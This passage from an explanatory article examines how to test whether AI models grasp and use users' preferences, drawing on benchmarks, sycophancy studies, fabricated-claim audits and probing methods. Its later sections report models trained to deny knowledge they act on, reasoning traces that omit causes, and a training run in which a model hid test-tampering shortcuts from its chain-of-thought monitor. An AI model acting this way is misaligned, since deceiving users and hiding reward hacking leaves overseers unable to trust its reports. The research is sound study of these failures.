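This happened in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29.0%. Li and colleagues call these personalisation attempts in the abstract, but each one is an average over many conversations, so the figure doesn't mean that 29% of individual answers got worse. The best combination scored 40.3, less than halfway to the known-preference score. The models asked fewer than two questions on average, and Li and colleagues think they often changed parts of the generic answer that had been fine.

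Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% of problems solved with no preference to 61.8% with known preferences and 60.1% in the discovery condition. The losses were largest in mathematics, but accuracy rose on some of the social tasks.

PREFDISCO's known-preference condition separates two failures. If a model does well with known preferences and badly after asking questions, it probably failed to find out what the user wanted. If it does badly in both, it failed to act on the preferences it had. But comparing the known-preference and no-preference conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the preference, because the no-preference condition also lacks the instruction to personalise. That instruction alone might make a model write more gently for everyone. To rule this out, the researchers could have given the model the same instruction with somebody else's preferences.

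### Searching for the words that made the difference

So far the tester has known which part of the input to change. But an assistant with memory may have dozens of notes about a user, any of which could have affected the answer. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes a way to search for the part that did.

The method starts from a property of the output that a classifier can detect, such as negative sentiment. It runs the original prompt many times and computes a score, for example the average sentiment. It then replaces one word at a time with underscores, runs each altered prompt many times, and checks whether the score crosses a chosen threshold. If masking single words isn't enough, it tries combinations. An explanation is a set of words that moves the score across the threshold when masked, provided that masking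 only part of the set doesn't.

In the simplest example, the older model GPT-2 wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Their average sentiment was negative, and removing "horrible" from the prompt made it positive. Some stories were still grim after the change, so the word explains the average but not every story.

The method can also produce odd results. The researchers asked a small model, OLMo, to continue a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate. A classifier labelled 8 of 10 continuations as right-leaning. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0, which makes sense, but masking the word "to" reduced it to 1. By Fisher's test, a drop from 8 to 1 has a probability of about 0.005 by chance alone. But the search tried every word in the headline, which made it more likely that at least one would produce such a drop by chance,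 so a result like this needs to be checked with a fresh set of runs.

The researchers checked whether their findings carried over to new headlines. OLMo wrote right-leaning text 49.8% of the time when given new headlines containing the words they had identified most often, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%.

Goethals and colleagues suggest that their method could in future be applied to personalisation by masking the user's stored data. A tester could hide one memory note at a time to see which one makes the assistant leave wine out of the risotto. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations are not well suited to default behaviour. If a model favours the same answer whatever the prompt, no edit will change the outcome, and the search will find nothing. They argue that this can be informative because it suggests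 that the cause lies in the model and not in the prompt. For the lunch request, that conclusion would be premature, because the search would also find nothing in a case of pre-emption.

### When the preference and the default agree

The cocktail result shows that the remark was a cause of most of the alcohol-free cocktails. We can only infer that it was also a cause of the sparkling water at lunch, because that was a different request.

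Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by defining information as non-influential if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. They state that their test measures dependence, not internal reliance. This is sensible if the aim is to tell users whether an answer would have been different without the information, but it leaves open how the model arrived at the answer.

The inference is often fair. The remark and the model are the same, and it would be a little strange for an assistant to consider that the user doesn't drink when asked about cocktails and ignore it when asked about lunch. But the word "cocktail" itself brings up alcohol, which may make the model more likely to use the remark than the word "lunch" does. Feng and colleagues found that assistants often fail to act on preferences they can recall, which is a reason not to assume that use in one task carries over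 to the next.

A tester can extrapolate less by also trying requests in between. Suppose the default answer is alcohol-free 5% of the time for cocktails, 40% for a dinner party and 70% for a picnic, and the remark raises all three rates to nearly 100%. It is then less plausible that the remark has no effect at lunch, where the default rate is 90%. But measuring the effect directly takes more answers as the default rate rises. Detecting a rise from 90% to 100% takes about 60 answers per version, while detecting a rise from 99% takes about 600.

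## Telling a grasp of the preference from a reaction to its words

The cocktail test showed that the assistant's answers depend on the remark about alcohol, which could have several explanations. The assistant may have grasped what the user wants. It may only be reacting to key words, so that "alcohol" near "not" makes it less likely to name spirits. Or it may be sycophantic and side with whatever the user seems to favour, because its training rewarded answers that please people.

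Any of these would make the cocktail alcohol-free, but they come apart on other requests from the same user:

| The user asks for | A grasp of the preference predicts | A different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A tiramisu recipe | A version without the usual Marsala or rum | The remark only affects requests about drinks |
| A gift for a colleague who loves wine | Possibly a bottle of wine | The assistant avoids alcohol whenever the remark is in the input |
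| A cocktail, after saying that they drink again | An ordinary cocktail | The assistant still follows the old remark |
| Agreement that anyone who has wine with dinner is an alcoholic | Polite disagreement | The assistant sides with the user |

An assistant that ignored the remark would probably pass every row except the tiramisu row. Restraint is therefore a sign of understanding only if the assistant also uses the preference where it matters.

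### Requests that never mention the topic

The tiramisu request tests *transfer*, because the preference matters but the request doesn't mention it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 such cases. Each pairs a preference with a request, designed so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference, which keeps the baseline rate low. In one, a user dislikes jazz and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans.

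The researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the request. Another model checked whether the answer respected the preference and was still helpful. Six models from that period succeeded in 62–80% of cases when the request came straight after the preference, but in fewer than 20% after ten unrelated turns.

In many of these failures, the model understood the preference but didn't apply it. In a smaller test on restaurant requests, GPT-4o followed the preference 7% of the time after ten turns. When the researchers added a sentence reminding it to consider what the user had said earlier, this rose to 98%, so the model could evidently connect the preference to the request.

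One result does look like a reaction to surface features. Models followed a preference more often when the user had also stated others, even unrelated or contradictory ones. A preference about hotels has no bearing on one about jazz, so the others probably made the model attend more to preferences in general, as the researchers also suspect.

A model could also pass the tiramisu test by reacting to key words. "Alcohol" and "Marsala" are related, so it might avoid the second after reading the first by association alone. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this kind of overlap by pairing past conversations with requests that have almost no measurable similarity in meaning to them. In one task, the model has to work out a user's occupation from their duties, recall which interests a standard theory of careers associates with it, and judge whether the user's hobbies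 match. Models fine-tuned for personalisation mostly learned surface correlations instead of the connection the task requires.

This gives some support to the key-word explanation, but the task also tests knowledge of vocational psychology. The correct answer follows from a theory about people in general, so a model could fail the task and still understand that someone doesn't drink.

### Preferences the user only hints at

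Users often reveal a preference without stating it. Someone might turn down the wine pairing at a restaurant, order tonic water, and ask for a tiramisu recipe a week later.

Zhao and colleagues also wrote each preference in two indirect forms. In one, the assistant offers several options and the user rejects some of them, such as a seafood platter. In the other, the user mentions the preference in a single sentence of a conversation about something else. When the request followed immediately, the six models respected the preference in 26–41% of cases for the first form and 19–40% for the second. With the reminder, every model reached at least 82% on both. As with the direct statements, the models were mostly able to respect the preferences but didn't do so by default.

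A preference is harder to grasp when it holds only in some contexts. A user might drink with friends but never with clients, and an assistant that recorded "does not drink" would be wrong about the evenings with friends. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 756 histories, each with eight past conversations and a new request. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The simulated users never state such rules and reveal them only through their feedback on the assistant's drafts.

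The model must first identify which preference applies to the new request. The researchers split the true preference and the model's version into small requirements and compared them. *Precision* is the share of the model's requirements that were correct, and *recall* is the share of the true requirements that the model found. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a precision of 49% and a recall of 65%. When it received only the conversations from the right context, its precision rose to 70% and its recall to 85%.

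The second task is to write the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.2 out of 10 for satisfying the preference when it had to infer it, and 9.6 when the researchers supplied it. So the model could follow the preference once it knew which one applied. DeepSeek-R1 also had trouble inferring the right preference. In a sample of 50 of its poor inferences, 86% used preferences from the wrong context.

### When the user changes their mind

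A third of the CUPID histories include a reversal, where the user previously wanted the opposite. Kim and colleagues expected these to be harder, but eight of the ten models did better on them than on histories with a consistent preference. This is probably because the models favoured recent conversations, and after a reversal, the conversations that show the current preference tend to come last.

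An assistant could therefore pass a simple updating test by always following the latest remark about alcohol. To catch this, a tester could add a later remark that should change nothing, such as "My brother has started drinking again."

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Some preferences change after a life event. The user mentions the event but never says that the preference has changed or what it is now. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. The model has to choose the best of five replies, one of which often fits the outdated preference.

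Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, answering 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Those scores are not as bad as they look, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without the history.

If the errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies, the reply based on the outdated preference would account for 25% of them. It accounted for 29.2% on average, and for more than 25% in every model, so the old preference has a consistent but small effect. The models did only 2.7 points better on preferences that had never changed, so much of the difficulty has other causes.

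A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the models fail to update. For 200 questions, the researchers supplied only the relevant conversations, so the models didn't have to search a long history. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.

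It is debatable whether the models should have made these inferences. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, most annotators chose the intended new preference on 87% of 60 sampled questions. But Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks, and only 17.5% of the events in their lives caused changes as large as those in the benchmark. For example, a user who gave up alcohol during pregnancy and later mentions that her daughter has started nursery may or may not be drinking again. A sensible assistant would ask her, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that.

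### When the preference should make no difference

An assistant can remember everything about a user and still apply that knowledge in the wrong places. *OP-Bench* (2026) notes that strong performance on memory tests can hide a poor fit with what users need.

PairPref, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, uses 1,227 pairs of situations to test whether an assistant refrains from using a preference where it doesn't apply. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. An assistant that reacted only to the preference's wording would treat both situations the same.

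When the models chose from four prepared replies, most could tell the situations apart. Seven of the eight picked the reply that followed the preference in 71–79% of cases where doing so was appropriate and in 12–23% of cases where it wasn't. When they wrote their own answers, all eight used the preference in both situations in at least 71% of pairs. Both answers were appropriate in only 4–18% of pairs.

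In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market and has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when picking from prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

Some users might have welcomed that advice, and someone who avoids alcohol for religious reasons may not want to buy wine for anyone, including a colleague. Because these judgements are contestable, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collects users' own judgements of answers that use memory in different ways, without a fixed rule for when personalisation is desirable.

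*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* studies the gap between choosing and writing. It labels every preference *Apply* or *Suppress*, based on labels from two earlier benchmarks. BenchPreS already had a yes-or-no label for whether a preference suits a formal message. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) had three labels: ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. The later paper turned "ignore" into *Suppress* and merged the other two into *Apply*, so a preference that would merely enrich an answer has the same label as one that the answer must respect.

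They then gave open models the same material in three ways:

- **Decide.** The model only labels each preference.
- **Answer.** The model only writes a reply, using the preferences selectively.
- **Decide and answer.** The model labels the preferences and then writes the reply.

When Gemma-4-31B was asked only to decide which BenchPreS preferences to use, it correctly labelled 99% of those it should suppress. But it still used those preferences heavily when it was asked only to answer, scoring 9.44 out of 10 for leakage. Models that reasoned before answering leaked about as much.

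In the third condition, wrong answers more often followed a wrong label than contradicted a correct one. Ministral-3-8B labelled 84% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences correctly when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to answer. A simple classifier could still read the correct label from the models' activations, so the information was still there.

To see what had changed, the researchers computed a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the two labels:

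$$s = \log p(\text{Apply}) - \log p(\text{Suppress})$$

A positive score means that the model favours *Apply*. In this measurement, the prompt mentioned that the model would have to write the reply, but the model never wrote it. Mentioning the reply raised Ministral-3-8B's average score on BenchPreS by about 3, which multiplies the odds of *Apply* by about 20. When the second step was only to print "Task completed.", the score hardly changed.

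The models still ranked the preferences almost as well as before, and suitable ones tended to score higher than unsuitable ones. But all the scores had shifted upwards, so more of the unsuitable ones passed the threshold. When Gemma labelled the preferences in a separate call and was then given its own labels, its leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.06, and it followed the suitable preferences as well as before.

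So a model can label a preference as irrelevant and still apply it. Asking an assistant whether a user's abstinence matters for a colleague's gift would not show whether the abstinence will affect its suggestions. Some of the shift may be a reasonable response to the instruction to write a personalised reply, but that instruction doesn't justify using preferences the model labels as irrelevant.

### When dependence on the user is a fault

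*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate. By this definition, leaving out the gin for someone who doesn't drink isn't sycophantic, because users are the authority on what they want to drink, though not on whether a colleague is an alcoholic.

The researchers generated 3,298 messages containing claims they had labelled in advance, for example as false or contested, and gave the messages to 14 models. Each message targeted one invented user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else hardly changed it. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

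This pattern would score very well in a counterfactual test. The right profile changes the answers and a stranger's profile doesn't, so a tester who ignored the content of the answers might conclude that the models understood the user. The same caution applies to the reversal experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which nearly all the answers switched sides when the user did.

Tailoring answers to the user can also do harm without any flattery, by narrowing the advice too much. For example, a user who doesn't drink might never hear about a good jazz bar. Wang and colleagues combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice, pooled all the suggestions, and marked which ones would be useful to each user. They then checked how many of these the personalised answers left out. Across 13 models, personal information worsened this narrowing by 41.7% on average.

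Giving a model more information about the user does not always make it more compliant, though. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared answers from nine models with and without a description of an invented user. On questions about personal problems, a judge model rated the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons (50% would mean no difference), but more accepting of how the user framed the problem in only 27%. In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position 70% of the time. Replacing the description with neutral text had no such effect in the one model they tested this way.

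Kelley and Riedl also had a model defend a user's long-term goal against ten rounds of objections that favoured an immediate preference. The model conceded more often as the rounds went on, and more often still when the objections drew on personal experience.

Sycophancy complicates the updating test. Suppose a user who is trying to stop drinking asks for a gin and tonic recipe. If the assistant objects and then provides it, the assistant may have accepted a real change of mind or given in to pressure. A tester could keep the request the same and vary how hard the user pushes. If the answer changes with the pressure, sycophancy is the better explanation.

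### Would passing every test show understanding?

An assistant that passed all these tests on many new requests with low baseline rates would meet the working definition of understanding. None of the models in these studies comes close. Even with a stricter prompt, GPT-6 Astra wrote two appropriate answers for only 27% of PairPref's pairs.

A model could do well on PrefEval by learning the pattern of its items. The obvious answer always violates the stated preference, so the model could avoid the obvious answer whenever it sees a preference. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on 80% of their topics, and it then beat every prompting method on the remaining 20%. It may have learned to check its answers against what the user said, which is close to understanding, or it may have learned the format of the test.

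PairPref could help tell these apart, because a model that always avoided the obvious answer would fail whenever it should set the preference aside. Success on both benchmarks would therefore be much more convincing than success on only one.

Language models also helped to write the items in these benchmarks, but the available checks don't suggest that this favours models with similar habits. Claude models scored 4.8 points lower on the HorizonBench questions that a Claude model had generated, and Kim and colleagues found no sign that Claude models had an advantage on CUPID.

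An assistant can learn a pattern and still understand the preference. A cook who leaves the Marsala out of a tiramisu also learned at some point that it contains alcohol. How far the pattern extends is important, and one way to test this is to keep the preference the same and change the reason for it. A user who isn't drinking because they're driving home would probably accept a spoonful of Marsala in a dessert. A user who avoids alcohol for religious reasons might refuse it, and someone recovering from alcoholism might not want alcohol-free beer either, even though it satisfies the literal request. An assistant that handled many such combinations correctly could not be reacting only to the word "alcohol", because that word is the same in all of them.

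## What the assistant and its maker say about the reasons

Those tests require dozens of requests and someone to judge the answers. A user who wonders why the assistant suggested sparkling water can ask it, and will probably get a reply like "because you told me you don't drink."

The model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the suggestion, one token at a time. Its input now contains the remark about alcohol, the request, the suggestion and the question "why?", so the explanation is very likely to mention the remark. Another model that had no part in choosing the drink could write the same explanation from the same conversation.

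The sentence claims that the user made the remark, which anyone can confirm by scrolling up, and that the remark caused the suggestion, which may still be false. If the remark played no part and the assistant gave its default answer, the word "because" is wrong. A *faithful explanation* names the causes that produced the answer.

The model may have some information about the real cause, because it can draw on the activations from when it picked the drink. But it never ran the conversation without the remark, so it can only predict what it would have suggested without it. Some researchers now try to train models to make such predictions.

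How much the explanation counts as evidence depends on how often the model would give it when it is false. Suppose the model cites the remark 95% of the time when the remark was a cause, and 90% of the time when it wasn't, because the remark is the most obvious reason to give. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so a user who started out 50% confident that the remark was a cause ends up 51% confident. The same explanation would be much stronger evidence from an assistant that often admitted, "I suggest that to most people."

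Training might make this worse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, several of the judge models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned details about the user. A developer who used such judges in training could end up with an assistant that says it used the user's preferences whether or not they affected the answer.

### Facts the user never gave

An explanation can also be wrong about the user. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users. One user worked as a software engineer in Seattle, had been rock climbing at the weekend, and had a cat that knocked over the coffee. The models then did six tasks for each user:

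- write a dating profile
- plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city
- write a letter of recommendation
- choose a $100 birthday gift
- describe the user's home
- say what stresses the user most

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted every claim about the user from the answers and sorted the claims into four classes:

| Class | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Someone who went climbing enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
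| Reasonable | Someone watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure | 31.1% |

The judge was also given the user's full profile, but had to classify claims using only the three facts, so a correct guess still counted as unsupported. In 95% of 400 cases, a human annotator who could not see the judge's labels agreed with it on whether the claim was supported.

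Stereotypes and fabrications together made up 41.6% of claims on average, and between 35% and 49% for every model. These figures make the problem sound worse than it is, because the prompt told the models to be specific and personalised, and a user who asks an assistant to describe their home is asking for a guess. Home descriptions had the highest rate, 57.8%, and gifts the lowest, 27.0%. The gift task is probably the best guide to a lunch suggestion, since the model could answer it from what the user had said.

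The experiment tested claims about users, not claims about causes, and either kind can be true when the other is false. Suppose an assistant recommends a lamp "because your apartment is modern". The user may live in a farmhouse, but the explanation could still be faithful if the assistant wrongly guessed that the home was a modern apartment and chose the lamp for that reason.

Sun and colleagues also had each model audit its own answers, showing it the three facts and using the same four classes. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its claims unsupported, the lowest rate of the 12 models, while the judge labelled 48.7% of them unsupported, the highest rate. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest self-audit rate at 58.2%, compared with 43.1% from the judge.

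Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide (−0.90 to +0.06), and the true correlation could be close to zero. Even then, users couldn't pick the more reliable assistant by comparing what assistants report about themselves. The researchers suspect that models differ mainly in how strictly they label, with lenient ones calling almost everything reasonable.

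The audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer came from the half that the judge rated worse and the other from the better half, the model's own audit was harsher on the worse answer at least 74% of the time for nine of the 12 models, and 58% of the time for Qwen3-8B. Guessing would give 50%.

The models were also more careful when asked directly. When they listed what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7–4.6% of their claims incorrect. An unsupported guess can be correct by chance, so this rate isn't strictly comparable with the 41.6%. Still, a user who asks "What do you know about me?" may get a cautious list that omits guesses the assistant will make when it writes something for them.

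### A model that denies what it acts on

A model can use a fact about the user and deny knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on 500 questions for which the user's gender mattered, such as questions about health guidelines. In one version, the answers always suited a woman. Further examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. No prompt or training example stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from the answers.

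The researchers then tested the model on new two-answer questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The original model scored near chance. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender. When asked the user's gender directly, the fine-tuned model said it had no information about it and couldn't determine it from the conversation.

The second half of that reply was true, since the conversation contained no clue. The model had learned its assumption in training and applied it to everyone, so the assumption was a default about the user, not a stated preference. The researchers had also taught the model to deny this knowledge, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often ordinary assistants do the same. But it does show that a model can use knowledge it denies having, and other researchers have found models that answer "not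 specified" while internally encoding the attribute.

Cywiński and colleagues also compared ways of uncovering the secret. A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess the gender. It had help from either text-based methods, which control only what the secret-keeping model reads and examine what it writes, or methods that read that model's activations. When the questions were direct and the secret-keeping model usually refused to answer, the best text-based methods let the auditor guess correctly more than 90% of the time. Activation-based methods also helped, but less.

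According to the researchers, a model can refuse without using the secret, so in many runs there was little to find in the activations. On ordinary questions, where the model needed the gender to answer, the auditor got useful information from the activations that it did not get from the same readings of the original model. So it is better to examine the activations while the assistant is choosing a drink than while it is denying that it knows anything about the user's drinking. The comparison may also overstate how well the text-based methods work, because a single round of fine-tuning could produce secrets that are easier to draw out than those a model acquires in normal training.

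### What a reasoning trace adds

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, the text in which they work towards an answer. The trace has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards because it is part of the input when the model picks the drink. If the model writes "the user doesn't drink, so no wine", those words can influence the choice.

But a reasoning trace can leave out a cause of the answer. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes models that learned in training to follow hints in the prompt, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The models chose A and gave other reasons for it, usually without mentioning the professor. After extra training that taught models to acknowledge such hints, they almost always did so.

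Training can also make a trace less informative, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

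Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, so the model had not become more honest in its work. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In 2025, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Scientists’ Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* that OpenAI had seen the same effect after deliberately penalising a model's reasoning.

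An assistant may have used a remark about alcohol even if its trace never mentions alcohol, especially if training discouraged it from mentioning such things. For instance, if a developer penalised an assistant for bringing up a user's health unprompted, the assistant might learn to leave health out of its reasoning while still acting on it. This is a conjecture, but the mechanism would be the same as in Google's run.

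Google's result does not show that assistants hide their use of preferences, and the 36.4% can't be used to estimate how often they do. An assistant usually has nothing to gain by concealing that it remembered a diet. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with readable reasoning from rewards that are aligned with it or unrelated to it. In one example, a length penalty led a model to use abbreviations that no longer revealed what it was reasoning about. A reward for answers that suit the user seems unlikely to cause such a conflict, because the model can mention the preference and still earn the reward. Google also tries to avoid the problem by not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage from the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

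Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts because a shortcut leaves signs in the finished solution. A glass of sparkling water doesn't show whether the assistant used a stated preference, so a tester would have to change the input to find unmentioned uses. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes interventions among its proposed ways to measure how much a trace reveals.

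The cocktail request would suit such a test. In the earlier example, all 30 answers were alcohol-free with the remark and only 2 of 30 without it, so the remark must have caused most of the 30. If 12 of the 30 traces never mentioned the user's abstinence, then at least some of those 12, and probably most, left out a cause of the answer. The test can't easily catch traces that cite the remark when it had no effect. With the lunch request, 27 of 30 answers were alcohol-free even without the remark, so when a trace cites it, the remark may have caused the answer or may just be a polite reason added to a default.

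### Memory lists and source labels

The companies that make assistants also provide information about why an assistant gave a particular answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT "may take that into account". If it suggests a green curry, the user can look in two places for the reason.

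The first is the list of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI calls its memory summary a high-level view that may leave out details, so a preference missing from the summary could still reach the model. An entry in the summary may also be the model's guess. In a small trial by Sun and colleagues, models kept notes on two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes. They still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had described their first trip to a big city for fun. The prompt had told the models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, which inflates the count but doesn't justify keeping the lifestyle entry.

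Some controls affect what the assistant mentions more than what information it has. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a piece of information without deleting the chat or file it came from. A user who chose it for the remark about alcohol might stop seeing the remark in explanations, but it might still affect the choice of drinks.

The second place to look for reasons is the label under the answer. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* reported the launch of a button that lists the saved memories or past chats behind a personalised response. OpenAI now says these sources contributed to personalisation, but warns that they may not include every factor that shaped the response. Its examples include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails, but not remarks made earlier in the same chat.

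OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how ChatGPT chooses which sources to list. If the software lists everything it retrieved and added to the input, the label shows that the preference was *present*, which is the first of the five claims that people combine in the word "understood". The model could still have suggested green curry for some reason other than the note about Thai food in its input. If the model instead reports which sources it used, the label is another stated reason and has the same weaknesses as "because you told me".

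Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, which announced a feature that draws on a user's email, photos and other data, goes further. It said users would not need to guess where an answer came from, because Gemini would try to point to the personal data behind it. If Gemini doesn't, users can ask. They are then back to relying on what the assistant tells them, but they can at least open and check an email it names.

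### Asking again without personalisation

The most useful control for this purpose is the option to rerun a question without personalisation. Google lets Gemini users regenerate a personalised response this way. ChatGPT users can do something similar by opening a temporary chat, choosing "Unpersonalized" before they start, and asking the same question again. Either way, they run a small counterfactual test, the *removed* version of the five described earlier.

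A single rerun is weak evidence that the preference made the difference. Suppose the personalised answer was sparkling water and the rerun gives wine. A model that ignored the preference and suggested wine 30% of the time would also produce this pair fairly often. The rerun provides a sample of the default answers, which the user can use to estimate the baseline rate.

Suppose that the user has no idea of the baseline rate and considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Suppose also that a model using the preference always follows it. If the first answer fitted, and $k$ out of $n$ reruns also fit, the likelihood ratio in favour of use is

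$$\frac{n+2}{k+1}$$

The reason is that, under these assumptions, the best estimate of the chance that a default answer fits is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. Starting from even odds, the user's belief changes as follows:

| Reruns without personalisation | Probability that the model used the preference |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One, with alcohol | 75% |
| One, without alcohol | 60% |
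| Ten, all with alcohol | 92% |
| Ten, all without alcohol | 52% |

One rerun therefore moves the probability by less than ten points either way. Ten reruns can give a fairly clear answer if the default is wine, but can leave the probability almost unchanged if the default is water. In the second case, the model may still have used the preference, because the preference may have pre-empted the default.

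The rerun also has to remove the stated preference and nothing else. Google notes that when a user turns personalisation off mid-chat, Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat. If those include the remark about alcohol, both answers can draw on it, and comparing them won't show whether it made a difference. The user would need to start a new chat that leaves the remark out. Turning personalisation off also removes other information about the user, so the answer could change because the assistant no longer uses their home town or budget.

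A user could try to isolate the effect of one preference by deleting it, but this is difficult. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, the same information may remain in files or connected apps, and deletions can take time to take effect. If a user deletes the remark, asks again at once and gets water, the assistant may still have access to the remark.

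It may be easier to supply the preference by hand. In an unpersonalised temporary chat, the user can type "I do not drink alcohol" before the request, then open another and type "I only like drinks with alcohol in them" for the *reversed* version of the test. However, an assistant that follows a typed preference may still overlook the same words in a long list of memories.

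## Finding the model's picture of the user in its activations

Researchers who have a model's weights can also look for the remark about alcohol in its activations. People outside the company that made it can do this only with open models.

### How a linear probe works

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property of the user from the activations. To build one for drinking habits, a researcher would:

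1. Collect labelled conversations, say 1,000 with users who don't drink and 1,000 with users who do.
2. Run the model on each conversation and save its activations at one layer and one token, often the last.
3. Train the classifier on 80% of the conversations.
4. Measure how often it is right on the other 20%, which it has never seen.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{does not drink}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

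Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ has one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and $b$, and uses $\sigma$ to turn the total into a probability. A total of 2, for example, becomes 88%. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself, in which case its accuracy would be weak evidence about the model.

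Even a high accuracy needs something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The *floor* is the score that simple features of the input can reach without the model's activations, and the *ceiling* is the best possible score from the full input. The useful number is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

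Suppose the drinking probe is right 90% of the time and the ceiling is 95%. If a program that only counts words is right 50% of the time, the probe closes 89% of the gap between that program's accuracy and the ceiling. If the program is right 85% of the time, the probe closes only half the gap.

Garg also rechecked four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, against a floor computed from the input text. Some of their claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

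Viegas (2024) raised a similar doubt in a talk, with the example of a user who writes, "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" A probe classifies this user as wealthy, but it may have detected an attribute of the words rather than of the person. One way to check would be to have the user write that their boss owns a Rolls-Royce, which uses almost the same words but doesn't imply that the user is rich.

### Why a readable preference may be unused

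A probe tests whether the preference is *represented*, the second of the five claims in the word "understood". The third claim, that the model *used* the preference, needs a different test, because the several thousand numbers a probe reads can hold a lot of information that later layers ignore. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) recounts that early work on probes found that networks may encode properties irrelevant to the task. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal, meaning present but not causally connected to the output.

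*Steering* tests for that connection by adding a vector $v$ to the activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

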